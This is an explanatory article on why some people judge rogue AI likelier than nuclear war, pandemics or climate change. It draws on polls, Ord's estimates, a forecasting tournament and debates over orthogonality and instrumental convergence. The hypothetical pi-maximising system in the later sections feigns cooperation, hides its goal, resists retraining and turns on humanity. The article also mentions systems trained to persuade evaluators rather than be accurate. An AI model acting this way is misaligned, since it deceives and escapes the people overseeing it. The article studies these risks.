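# Why some people judge rogue AI likelier than other catastrophes: beliefs about machine competence and benevolence, and the psychology of AI risk

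## What rogue AI means and how a risk estimate is built up

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence system that its makers and users can no longer correct or stop, and that pursues aims they did not intend. Some AI researchers and some forecasters think it is more likely to cause human extinction than nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Other specialists find the idea implausible, and in polls up to 2025 the public mostly ranked it below these older dangers. The dispute is partly about engineering, including how capable machines will become and how well their makers can direct them, and partly about whether a very capable machine would treat people well. A fair amount of the disagreement is only apparent, because people use the same phrase for several events.

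### Rogue AI, misuse and malfunction

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe four sources of disaster. In malicious use, a person uses an AI system to cause harm, such as a terrorist who has a chatbot design a pathogen. In an AI race, companies or armies deploy unsafe systems because a rival might get there first. Organisational risks are accidents at careless institutions, such as a laboratory that lets a dangerous system leak. The fourth source is rogue AIs, "systems that pursue goals against our interests". The terrorist's chatbot is not rogue, however much harm it causes, because it does what its user wants. The categories overlap, since a race between companies might lead one of them to release a system that nobody can control.

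A rogue AI could kill people without intending to, as a side effect of pursuing another goal. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts imagined events that kill all or almost all humans by who intends the killing: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. Rogue AI covers the last case and part of the first. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that the danger does not require the familiar film plot, in which a machine becomes conscious and turns on its creators. More resources and freedom from interruption may help a system with its task, and people can prevent both. Sienicki and Sienicki do not think every capable AI must seek power, because whether a system acts on this incentive depends on its objective and constraints.

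Rogue AI also differs from ordinary software failure. A payroll program that pays everyone twice has no aim to keep pursuing, and someone will switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment from February of that year, uses "loss of control" only for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It also describes two ways unintended aims arise. A developer may reward an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment, feedback on their answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but did not make them more accurate. Or a system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The systems in both experiments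 had unintended aims, but nobody would call them rogue, because the researchers could stop them at any time.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared definitions of loss of control and found no agreed one. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal mentions systems that deviate from rules their operators set, while several other definitions require that there be no clear way to regain control. Stix and colleagues prefer a scale, from a "deviation" that people can contain fairly easily up to a "strict" loss of control that ends in extinction. They also allow that control could fail through a "pure malfunction", without the system having any unintended aim. Such a malfunction is not rogue AI, but a poll question about extinction "caused by AI" covers it, as well as extinction caused by terrorists using AI.

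### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

A catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, though studies differ on how large. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites one threshold of 10 million deaths (or 10 trillion dollars of damage) and another of 10% of the world's population, which is about eighty times as many deaths.

Extinction is the death of all, or nearly all, human beings. It needs its own argument because people live scattered across very different environments, and some would adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would each fail. Evidence that AI could do terrible damage supports only the first step of that argument.

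An existential catastrophe is extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives examples that leave people alive, such as a nuclear war after which a small remnant never rebuilds an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to rule the world forever. Including such cases matters especially for AI, because people could in principle live comfortably after losing control over their future. The boundaries of the category are disputable. Greaves measures the loss in terms of value, and on that measure a takeover by intelligent, sentient machines need not count as a catastrophe.

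Surveys often combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a question that AI researchers answered in 2023, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no date specified. The median answer among 1,321 respondents was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority with high estimates pulled the average up. The 5% covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so writers who quote it as the researchers' estimate of extinction are misreading it.

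The slang term "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI brings about some final disaster, is even looser. Some people use it to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, defines it to cover extinction, near-extinction and the loss of the ability to make meaningful choices, over a few thousand years. The definition excludes a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in private life. An estimate on those terms will be higher than one for extinction by 2100.

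### Concern and probability

A risk estimate is a person's stated probability that a specific harm will happen by a specific date. Concern is how much the prospect troubles that person. Researchers on risk perception have long separated the two. According to *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, several influential theories distinguish beliefs about how severe and how probable a harm is from feelings such as fear. *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* applies the same distinction to an everyday danger, accidents in the home.

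Polls show that people's worry about a catastrophe does not always match how likely they think it is. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered US voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since a voter can dread extinction and still put the cost of living first. A 2023 YouGov poll of Americans suggested the reverse, that people can also worry about things they do not expect. Around seven in ten were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, both among people who never used AI tools and among those who used them often. Yet only 51% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that the human race would end from any cause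 within the next thousand years, and 18% within the next ten.

A third kind of question measures neither. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 US adults to select up to three causes of human extinction that they considered most likely. Respondents could select three even if they thought every cause was very improbable.

### Competence and benevolence

People judge strangers on whether they intend harm and whether they could carry it out. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, trace these two questions through decades of social psychology, where they correspond to perceived benevolence and perceived competence. Perceived benevolence, which several studies call warmth or morality, is how far people think an agent means well by others. Perceived competence is how able people think the agent is to achieve its aims. Psychologists usually treat the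 two dimensions as separable, since a brilliant person may be selfish.

People seem to ask both questions about machines. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024) similarly divides trust in AI into whether a system does what its users need and whether it shows good intentions towards them. "Meaning well" is a loose phrase for software, and here it means only that the system's aims leave room for human welfare. A system with enough power could be as deadly if it were indifferent to people as if it were malicious.

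Competence alone doesn't determine whether people feel threatened, since a surgeon's skill is reassuring and a burglar's is not. *Beyond the Machine* (2026) proposes that competence generally makes an AI system seem useful, but that a very competent system can seem domineering and threatening if it acts on its own authority rather than as a tool under someone's control. People's worry therefore depends heavily on whether they expect competent machines to be benevolent too. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis hold that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, but many ordinary people in Myers and Everett's experiments infer goodness from intelligence.

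### Four factors multiplied

A person who wants to put a number on extinction by rogue AI can break the question into four steps:

1. Developers build a very capable AI system by the date in question.
2. The system has harmful aims, given that they build it.
3. Human control over it fails, given that it has such aims.
4. Extinction follows, given that control fails.

The estimate is the product of the four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. The third, for instance, is the chance of losing control of a system that is both very capable and badly directed, which may be far higher than the chance of losing control of an AI picked at random.

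Published estimates work in a similar way. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the risk into six steps, from whether building the relevant systems becomes feasible to whether the resulting loss of human power amounts to an existential catastrophe. He multiplied their probabilities (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%) to reach about 5% by 2070, and called the numbers subjective and unstable. Cappelen and colleagues instead start with four ways humanity could survive, all of which must fail for it to be destroyed: science stalls, governments ban the research, the machines have tolerable goals, or people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

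The figures in the table are illustrative and do not come from a survey. They show one person's estimate before and after a change of mind about how competent machines will be.

| Beliefs | System built | Harmful aims | Control fails | Extinction follows | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate view of competence | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.32% |
| High view of competence, same view of aims | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.8% |
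| High view of competence, benevolence inferred from it | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.38% |

In the second row, the person expects more of machines but has changed no other belief. They now think a very capable system is almost certain to arrive, which raises the first factor by about a fifth. They also think it would be harder to contain and more able to cause a catastrophe, which multiplies the third factor by two and a half and the fourth by four. The estimate becomes almost twelve times as large, mostly because of the third and fourth factors.

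In the third row, the same person also assumes that such an intelligent machine would probably be decent. This lowers the chance of harmful aims from 0.2 to 0.02 and brings the estimate nearly back to its first-row value. If the chance had dropped below about 0.017, the estimate would have been lower than in the first row. Optimism about machine competence can therefore raise or lower a risk estimate, depending on what the person believes about the machine's aims. The estimate alone does not show which beliefs produced it. The people in the first and third rows would give a pollster almost the same answer, though they disagree about nearly everything. Those in the second and third rows agree completely about what machines will be able to do, but their estimates of the danger differ tenfold.

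Real beliefs are more complicated than those in the table. Greater competence might raise the second factor, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback that trains them. It might also lower the third, if developers can use some AI systems to supervise others. The estimate also depends on which outcome is being considered. Someone who holds the beliefs in the first row and thinks that half of all such failures of control would be permanent, whether or not anyone died, should put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1.6% and the risk of extinction at 0.32%.

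Breaking the estimate into steps is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling the disagreement, and there are good reasons not to rely on the exact product. Cappelen and colleagues, who identify four routes to survival, show how seemingly modest differences compound. A pessimist who gives each route a 10% chance, if the previous ones have failed, gets a 66% probability of destruction. An optimist who gives each route 90% gets 0.01%, which is 6,561 times smaller. The number of steps also affects the result. A person who answers "fifty-fifty" throughout gets 6.25% with four steps and 1.6% with six. Sienicki and Sienicki object to any universal multiplication of this kind because it hides differences between pathways, and a gradual surrender of decisions to machines does fit the four steps badly. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is between 10% and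 20%, told CNN, as quoted by Axios, that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

Judging rogue AI likelier than other catastrophes means comparing at least two probabilities, and beliefs about machine competence can change all of them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that safe and powerful AI could automate many measures for averting other disasters. Suppose, for illustration, that a person puts extinction by pandemic at 1% and by rogue AI at 0.7%. If that person comes to expect AI-designed vaccines to halve the pandemic risk to 0.5%, rogue AI becomes the likelier of the two, even though its own estimate hasn't changed. But ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how AI could also make war more destructive or speed up hazardous biology, which would raise the estimates for war and pandemics. Some catastrophes also fit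 more than one category. If a rogue system killed everyone with an engineered virus, one forecaster might count it under AI and another under pandemics.

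## Where rogue AI ranks among feared catastrophes

When pollsters ask the public for likely causes of human extinction, nuclear war usually comes first, but AI came first in a large forecasting tournament in 2022. The order also depends on the size of the disaster. The tournament's generalists thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but less likely to kill everyone.

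Most of these comparisons concern "AI" or "robots", terms that cover misuse as well as rogue AI, so rogue AI on its own can rank no higher than AI in general.

### The public's ranking

In August 2025, when YouGov let Americans pick up to three likely causes of extinction, 16% picked "robots / artificial intelligence", placing it fifth of eleven named causes and one point ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* covers nine countries polled that month. The share choosing AI ranged from 9% to 16%, with the United States at the top, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. YouGov repeated the question in the United States in late September, in a survey mostly about religious predictions of the end of the world. According to YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), AI fell to 12% and seventh place, just behind a religious apocalypse.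 In samples of about 1,100 people, a four-point drop is about the most that chance alone would usually produce, so it is weak evidence that opinions changed.

The table compares the August poll with two surveys with differently worded questions. The middle column comes from an April 2023 YouGov poll, and the last from *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), a study for the think tank Rethink Priorities. The study's nuclear category includes other weapons of mass destruction, and its asteroid category includes other cosmic events such as solar flares.

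| Cause of extinction | US 2025: picked it among up to three likeliest | US 2023: at least somewhat concerned about it | Britain 2024: listed it without prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 66% | 42% |
| Climate change | 34% | 52% | 58% |
| Pandemic | 26% | 53% | 37% |
| Asteroid | 22% | 37% | 25% |
| AI | 16% | 46% | 9% |

AI ranks higher when people are asked how concerned they are about it than when they are asked how likely it is to end humanity. In the 2023 poll, it came fifth of nine possible causes for concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change, but seventh for likelihood. Some 44% thought it at least somewhat likely to end humanity, which put it ahead of only a global inability to have children and an alien invasion. More people thought an asteroid was likely to end humanity than thought AI was, but fewer were concerned about asteroids.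 One possible reason is that the likelihood question gave no date, so a person could reasonably expect a very large asteroid to arrive eventually without worrying about it.

The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. YouGov first asked people about extinction in general, without naming a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked the same people about extinction by nuclear weapons, 66% expressed concern. These answers are hard to reconcile, because anyone who worries about one cause of extinction has a reason to worry about extinction. YouGov attributes the discrepancy to the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to find a specific story more plausible than the general event that includes it. If naming a cause inflates concern about every hazard by a similar amount, the ranking still holds even though the percentages are too high.

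In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to choose the single most likely cause of extinction from a short list. It estimated that 42% of the population would choose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI, which came last of the five specific causes. This format understates concern about any danger that many people would rank second or third. Still, doubts about what machines will be able to do don't easily explain AI's low rank, because 67% in the same survey thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people.

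### What comes to mind without a list

To avoid prompting people with a list, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to write down three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They estimate that 9% of the population would mention AI, about the same share as would mention natural disasters. In a 2023 YouGov poll that gave Britons a list, about 17% chose AI. YouGov's respondents picked about two answers on average, while nearly all of Elsey and Moss's gave three, which should have made AI's share higher in their survey, not lower. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until somebody mentions it, or may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

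The share of people in the United States who mention AI unprompted as a possible cause of human extinction seems to be rising. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tracks public awareness of the danger, asks samples of 300 people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. Otto, who reports the results, counts everyone who mentions AI, robots or computers. This share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey.

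The rise from 7% to 24% is much too large to be sampling error. But the respondents come from Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money, and Otto calls the measurement rough and says some participants do not take every question seriously. The series also counts only mentions of AI, so it cannot show whether AI has overtaken pandemics or asteroids. About three-quarters of the latest sample did not mention AI.

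### Rankings that change for other reasons

AI's ranking can change even when opinions about AI do not. YouGov's *Human extinction 2022* (2022) reports that in January 2022, 43% of Britons picked nuclear war and 42% picked climate change, while AI came ninth. After Russia invaded Ukraine, YouGov's *Nuclear fears rise among extinction worries* reports, the share choosing nuclear war rose to 61%, while the shares for other causes barely changed.

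The limit of three answers similarly affects comparisons between groups. In the August 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI. This does not necessarily mean that Republicans fear it more, because 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, and Democrats also picked pandemics more often. Elsey and Moss suspected the same effect in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to mention AI and much less likely than most to mention climate change.

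Answers to questions without such a limit suggest the opposite. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned in 2026. The two groups had been nearly level in 2023. The poll compared people by ideology rather than party, and measured concern rather than perceived likelihood, but it gives some reason to doubt that Republicans fear AI more.

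A few groups rank AI above one of the older dangers. In the August 2025 poll, Republicans picked AI more often than climate change. Among Americans under 30, AI came third at 21%, one percentage point ahead of pandemics, but that lead means little in a group of 293 people. In the same group, 61% picked nuclear war.

### Fear in 2026

Two surveys from 2026 put AI considerably higher, though neither asked about extinction. Chapman University asks Americans each year about a long list of fears, from illness in the family to world war. AI entered the top ten for the first time in the spring 2026 survey, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Corrupt government officials came first, as they do year after year, and another world war came second. AI "harming the political process" came third and AI hurting the economy came seventh, both above climate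 change.

The other survey, by the research firm Public First, covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than named immigration or energy security (GZERO Media, 2026).

These results do not show that the public now shares the specialists' ranking, because people can fear what AI will do to elections without expecting it to kill anyone. But they do make it harder to explain the public's ranking by saying that people never think about AI. Polls about AI alone also don't show how people rank it against other catastrophes. In September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but they could be more concerned about war.

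### Ord's estimates

The best-known estimates that rank rogue AI first come from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates the probability that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He uses "unaligned" AI to mean AI whose aims conflict with human interests, which is close to what "rogue AI" means.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate for the next century |
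|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

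Ord puts the total at about 1 in 6. He calls his figures rough orders of magnitude and warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if the AI figure were three times too high and the nuclear figure three times too low, the existential risk from AI would still be about eleven times that from nuclear war. Ord differs most sharply from the public over asteroids. More Americans picked asteroids than AI in August 2025, while he thinks AI is 100,000 times more likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

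The estimates for natural hazards are better supported than the rest. Geologists and astronomers can count past eruptions and impacts, and humanity's long survival limits how frequent the deadliest ones can be. No such record exists for AI or engineered diseases, so Ord's figures for them are his own considered judgements. The highest estimates on the list are therefore the least certain. The list also counts existential catastrophes that leave people alive, which raises the figure for AI more than the one for asteroids.

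Some organisations that work on these risks have similar priorities. In *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours puts AI and catastrophic pandemics at the top of its list of pressing problems, and says that climate change, though harmful, is not very likely to cause extinction. Ord advises 80,000 Hours, so its agreement with him is not independent confirmation. Its list also gives extra weight to problems that receive too little attention, so a top ranking partly reflects neglect.

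Other specialists reject the ranking. Axios reports that Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and the founder of AMI Labs, regards any probability of AI doom as a wild guess, but has called AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A ranking from one philosopher, or from people who work on AI risk, may reflect who chose to enter the field. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to avoid this problem by having specialists argue with outsiders in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or other subjects relevant to human survival.

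Participants first made their forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts about biological dangers, superforecasters then joined groups of other superforecasters, and experts joined groups of other experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. The incentives rewarded accuracy and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

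The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The institute's full report, released in 2023, gives these median probabilities for the period through 2100. The specialists in each row work on that row's hazard.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in the hazard |
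|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear war | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Both groups rated AI the most likely of these causes of extinction, about five times as likely as nuclear war. They also rated engineered pathogens below AI, at 0.01% among superforecasters and 1% among specialists. Even people who think extinction is unlikely may rank AI first among these causes. The median superforecaster did so while putting the chance of extinction from AI at less than 1 in 250.

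The figures in the specialists' column come from different people. Experts on AI supplied the 3% and experts on nuclear weapons the 0.55%. If people tend to enter a field because they think its subject is dangerous, and this tendency is stronger in AI safety than in nuclear policy, the comparison will exaggerate the difference between the two risks. The superforecasters' column is better evidence for the ranking because the same people judged every hazard, although they were less expert in each one.

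### Why the order changes between catastrophe and extinction

The superforecasters thought nuclear war about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median estimates gives a rough idea of their reasoning. It implies that about 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 1 in 6 AI catastrophes. For the specialists, the fractions are about 1 in 15 and 1 in 4. These fractions are approximate because the ratio of two medians is not necessarily the median of the individual forecasters' ratios.

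A nuclear war could kill billions of people through blast, fire and famine, but it would end when the weapons ran out or the governments firing them collapsed. Nothing would then be looking for the survivors, and some would live far from any target, in places where food could still grow. Ord makes this point about New Zealand, which is one reason *The Precipice* puts the existential risk from nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000. Unlike a nuclear weapon, a pathogen spreads by itself, but it needs people to carry it and would have trouble reaching isolated islands once ships and aircraft stopped.

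A rogue AI with continuing aims could respond to what the survivors did, and might prevent them from rebuilding. If it still regarded them as an obstacle, or needed the land and energy they depended on, it would have a reason to continue after the first disaster. This argument assumes the AI could keep itself running after much of human industry had gone. A less capable system might do great damage and then break down. The gap between the 1-in-6 and the 1-in-54 therefore depends on a belief about how competent the AI would be. Someone who expects only moderately capable machines has less reason to put AI ahead of nuclear war on the extinction question.

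The distinction between extinction and catastrophe may also partly explain why the public and the forecasters differ. Pollsters ask about extinction, but respondents with a few seconds to answer may think of the worst disaster that seems at all likely. If so, a person who picks nuclear war agrees with the superforecasters' ranking for catastrophes. None of the polls tests this directly, and it would not explain why asteroids rank above AI.

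### How the tournament's forecasts have held up

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months of argument the specialists were still more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and neither group had materially changed the other's views. The gap for AI is wide in percentage points but less unusual as a ratio. The specialists' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times theirs for nuclear war.

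Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, but by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across that question and three on tests of language models, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

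The scores do not support the conclusion that the specialists are also right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found. Specialists were more wrong than superforecasters about the price of green hydrogen, for example, which they expected to fall much further than it did. Participants' short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-run risks.

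The errors about AI are mainly relevant to whether and how soon developers will build very capable systems. A superforecaster who learned from them should raise that part of the estimate, but might still think that such systems will have tolerable aims or that people will keep control of them.

The scores give only modest support for preferring the forecasters' ranking to the public's. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored at a level that would have placed them around the third percentile of the tournament. Yet individual participants failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen. Such a rule is right about any rare event, including extinction, until the event happens.

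## The view that competence is what makes machines dangerous

Many people who consider rogue AI the most likely catastrophe think that intelligence does not by itself give a machine good aims, and that nearly any aim gives a capable planner a reason to gather resources and stay switched on. If they are right, a more competent machine is more dangerous unless its makers get its aims right, even if it has no wish to harm anyone.

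People can hold this view without fearing the systems that exist now. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He also called the risk from present models low. He worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, which might arise when AI systems improve themselves.

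### Intelligence without good aims

Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis and gave it its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a machine that used superhuman intelligence to calculate digits of pi would be strange but still intelligent. Because the definition is so narrow, even a philosopher who thinks that fully rational beings must act morally can accept the thesis. A machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty lets people grasp moral reasons.

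Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), defends the orthogonality thesis but concedes that it is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal was to become less efficient would not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent that had it. Armstrong excludes such cases and argues that anyone who still rejects the thesis must believe there is some goal that no efficient system could have, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to build one. This is especially hard to believe of goals that intelligent people have already had. Armstrong's examples of scientists who did evil include Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme in the Second World War. An earlier draft of the paper includes a question from an online commentator, who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be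 before it started feeding the hungry.

All this concerns which minds are possible more than which minds companies will build. Joseph Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that intelligence and decency might still go together in practice. Armstrong therefore advises developers only that they can't rely on high intelligence to supply good goals and have to instil them deliberately. But the view that competence is dangerous doesn't need a much stronger claim than that, only that harmful aims don't become less likely by themselves as machines improve.

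### Different aims, similar plans

The other half of the argument is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. Bostrom lists five intermediate goals that make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal: continuing to exist, keeping the same final goal, becoming better at thinking, having better technology and controlling more resources. An agent can have reason to pursue these without an instinct for survival. The pi machine has a reason to stay on only because it can't calculate pi when it is off.

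Modest goals do not necessarily avoid the problem. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the agent would carry on if checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent with equally powerful rivals, which might find that expansion is not worth the resources it takes.

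A competent machine could become dangerous without malice. Suppose a company trains a system to do mathematics and accidentally produces one whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi. While the system is weak, its best plan is to be useful, because the company will then keep it running and buy it more computers. As it gets better at planning, it can work out that people own most of the computers it could use and might retrain it if they discovered its goal. Its goal still has nothing to do with people, but they are now an obstacle to it. It has reason to keep cooperating as long as it would probably lose a conflict. Bostrom writes that its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect more digits of pi from destroying humanity than from cooperating.

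In this story, competence helps the system recognise that power is useful and makes an attempt to take power more likely to succeed. It also makes good behaviour harder to interpret, because a weak system would cooperate whether its aims were good or bad. Of the four factors in a risk estimate, competence therefore raises the chances that control fails and that extinction follows. The orthogonality thesis gives a reason not to expect a lower chance of harmful aims to offset this.

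### Would a capable machine really seek that much power?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we can't infer what an agent will do from what would be useful to it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that instrumental convergence supports a prediction of existential catastrophe only if it is the much stronger claim that many kinds of intelligent agent would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. The pi machine makes that claim look easy to support because it has a single goal and nothing to weigh against it.

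People who expect something like the pi machine usually do so because training is imprecise. Thorstad accepts this premise, and describes a system that learned to put a bucket over its head because its trainers rewarded it for seeing few unwatered tomatoes. But he thinks the mistakes in the known examples are far too small, and the systems often far too simple, to support a forecast of catastrophe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligence that was asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours so that it could run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, its reply rejected the plan and stated that its aim would be to save lives and not to cause needless harm.

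That answer is good evidence that language models understand what people mean by an instruction, but weaker evidence about what a much more capable model would do with real power, because a system with bad aims would also have reason to give it. Thorstad himself notes that a system intent on disempowering people would be unlikely to announce it.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals favour seeking power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known attempt in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can end up in any of six states. In one it is switched off for good, and in the other five it is still running. There are 720 ways to assign six different values to these states, and each gives the agent a different set of preferences. The "off" state ranks highest in only 120 of them, so five-sixths of the possible agents would rather stay on.

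Thorstad replies by replacing the single "off" state with twenty harmless ones, such as counting sheep in various ways, which the agent can move between but never leave. There are now 25 states, and by the same counting method 80% of possible agents would prefer to count sheep. If that result is right, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it seems absurd, because a clever agent would realise that the twenty states amount to much the same thing, then counting states is not a good way to predict behaviour. The method also treats every shuffle of an agent's values as equally relevant, although developers do not choose an AI's values by shuffling. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her, and the number of other crimes he could commit against her doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

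These objections seem to me strong against the claim that almost any intelligent machine would try to take over.

They do not establish how often real training produces aims bad enough to matter in systems capable enough to act on them, and we cannot work that out from Turner's counting method or Thorstad's examples.

### Why an agent differs from a virus or a warhead

The forecasting tournament's participants gave AI a larger share of the risk of extinction than of lesser catastrophes. The reason Carlsmith's report offers is that a rogue AI could anticipate attempts to stop it. The damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or adapt to the clean-up. Carlsmith accepts that pathogens and computer viruses are closer to AI because they copy themselves, but they can't plan.

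Research on extinct species supports part of this argument. Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* explains why predators and diseases seldom wipe out a species. Prey evolve defences, and predators starve when prey become scarce. A pathogen that kills too many of its hosts runs out of hosts to infect. Human hunters largely escaped these limits because they could eat many foods, coordinate and use tools. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, around 34% of mammals went extinct, compared with an expected 4% or so. Steinhardt follows a review that attributes the extinctions mainly to humans and partly to climate change. The hunters presumably wanted food, not extinctions, so this is a fairly good precedent for competence that kills without malice.

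It is an imperfect precedent for AI. Carlsmith discusses a similar comparison, in which the fate of chimpanzees depends on humans because humans are more intelligent. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the machines they build.

Steinhardt adds that a species cannot exterminate another it depends on and survive, as with a predator that has only one kind of prey. An AI that needed people to run power stations and make computer chips would have to replace a great deal of human labour before it could survive human extinction. Carlsmith notes that in a conflict, AI systems might keep backup copies, be immune to biological weapons and have no known location to retaliate against, but people would have the advantage that the world's infrastructure suits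 human use.

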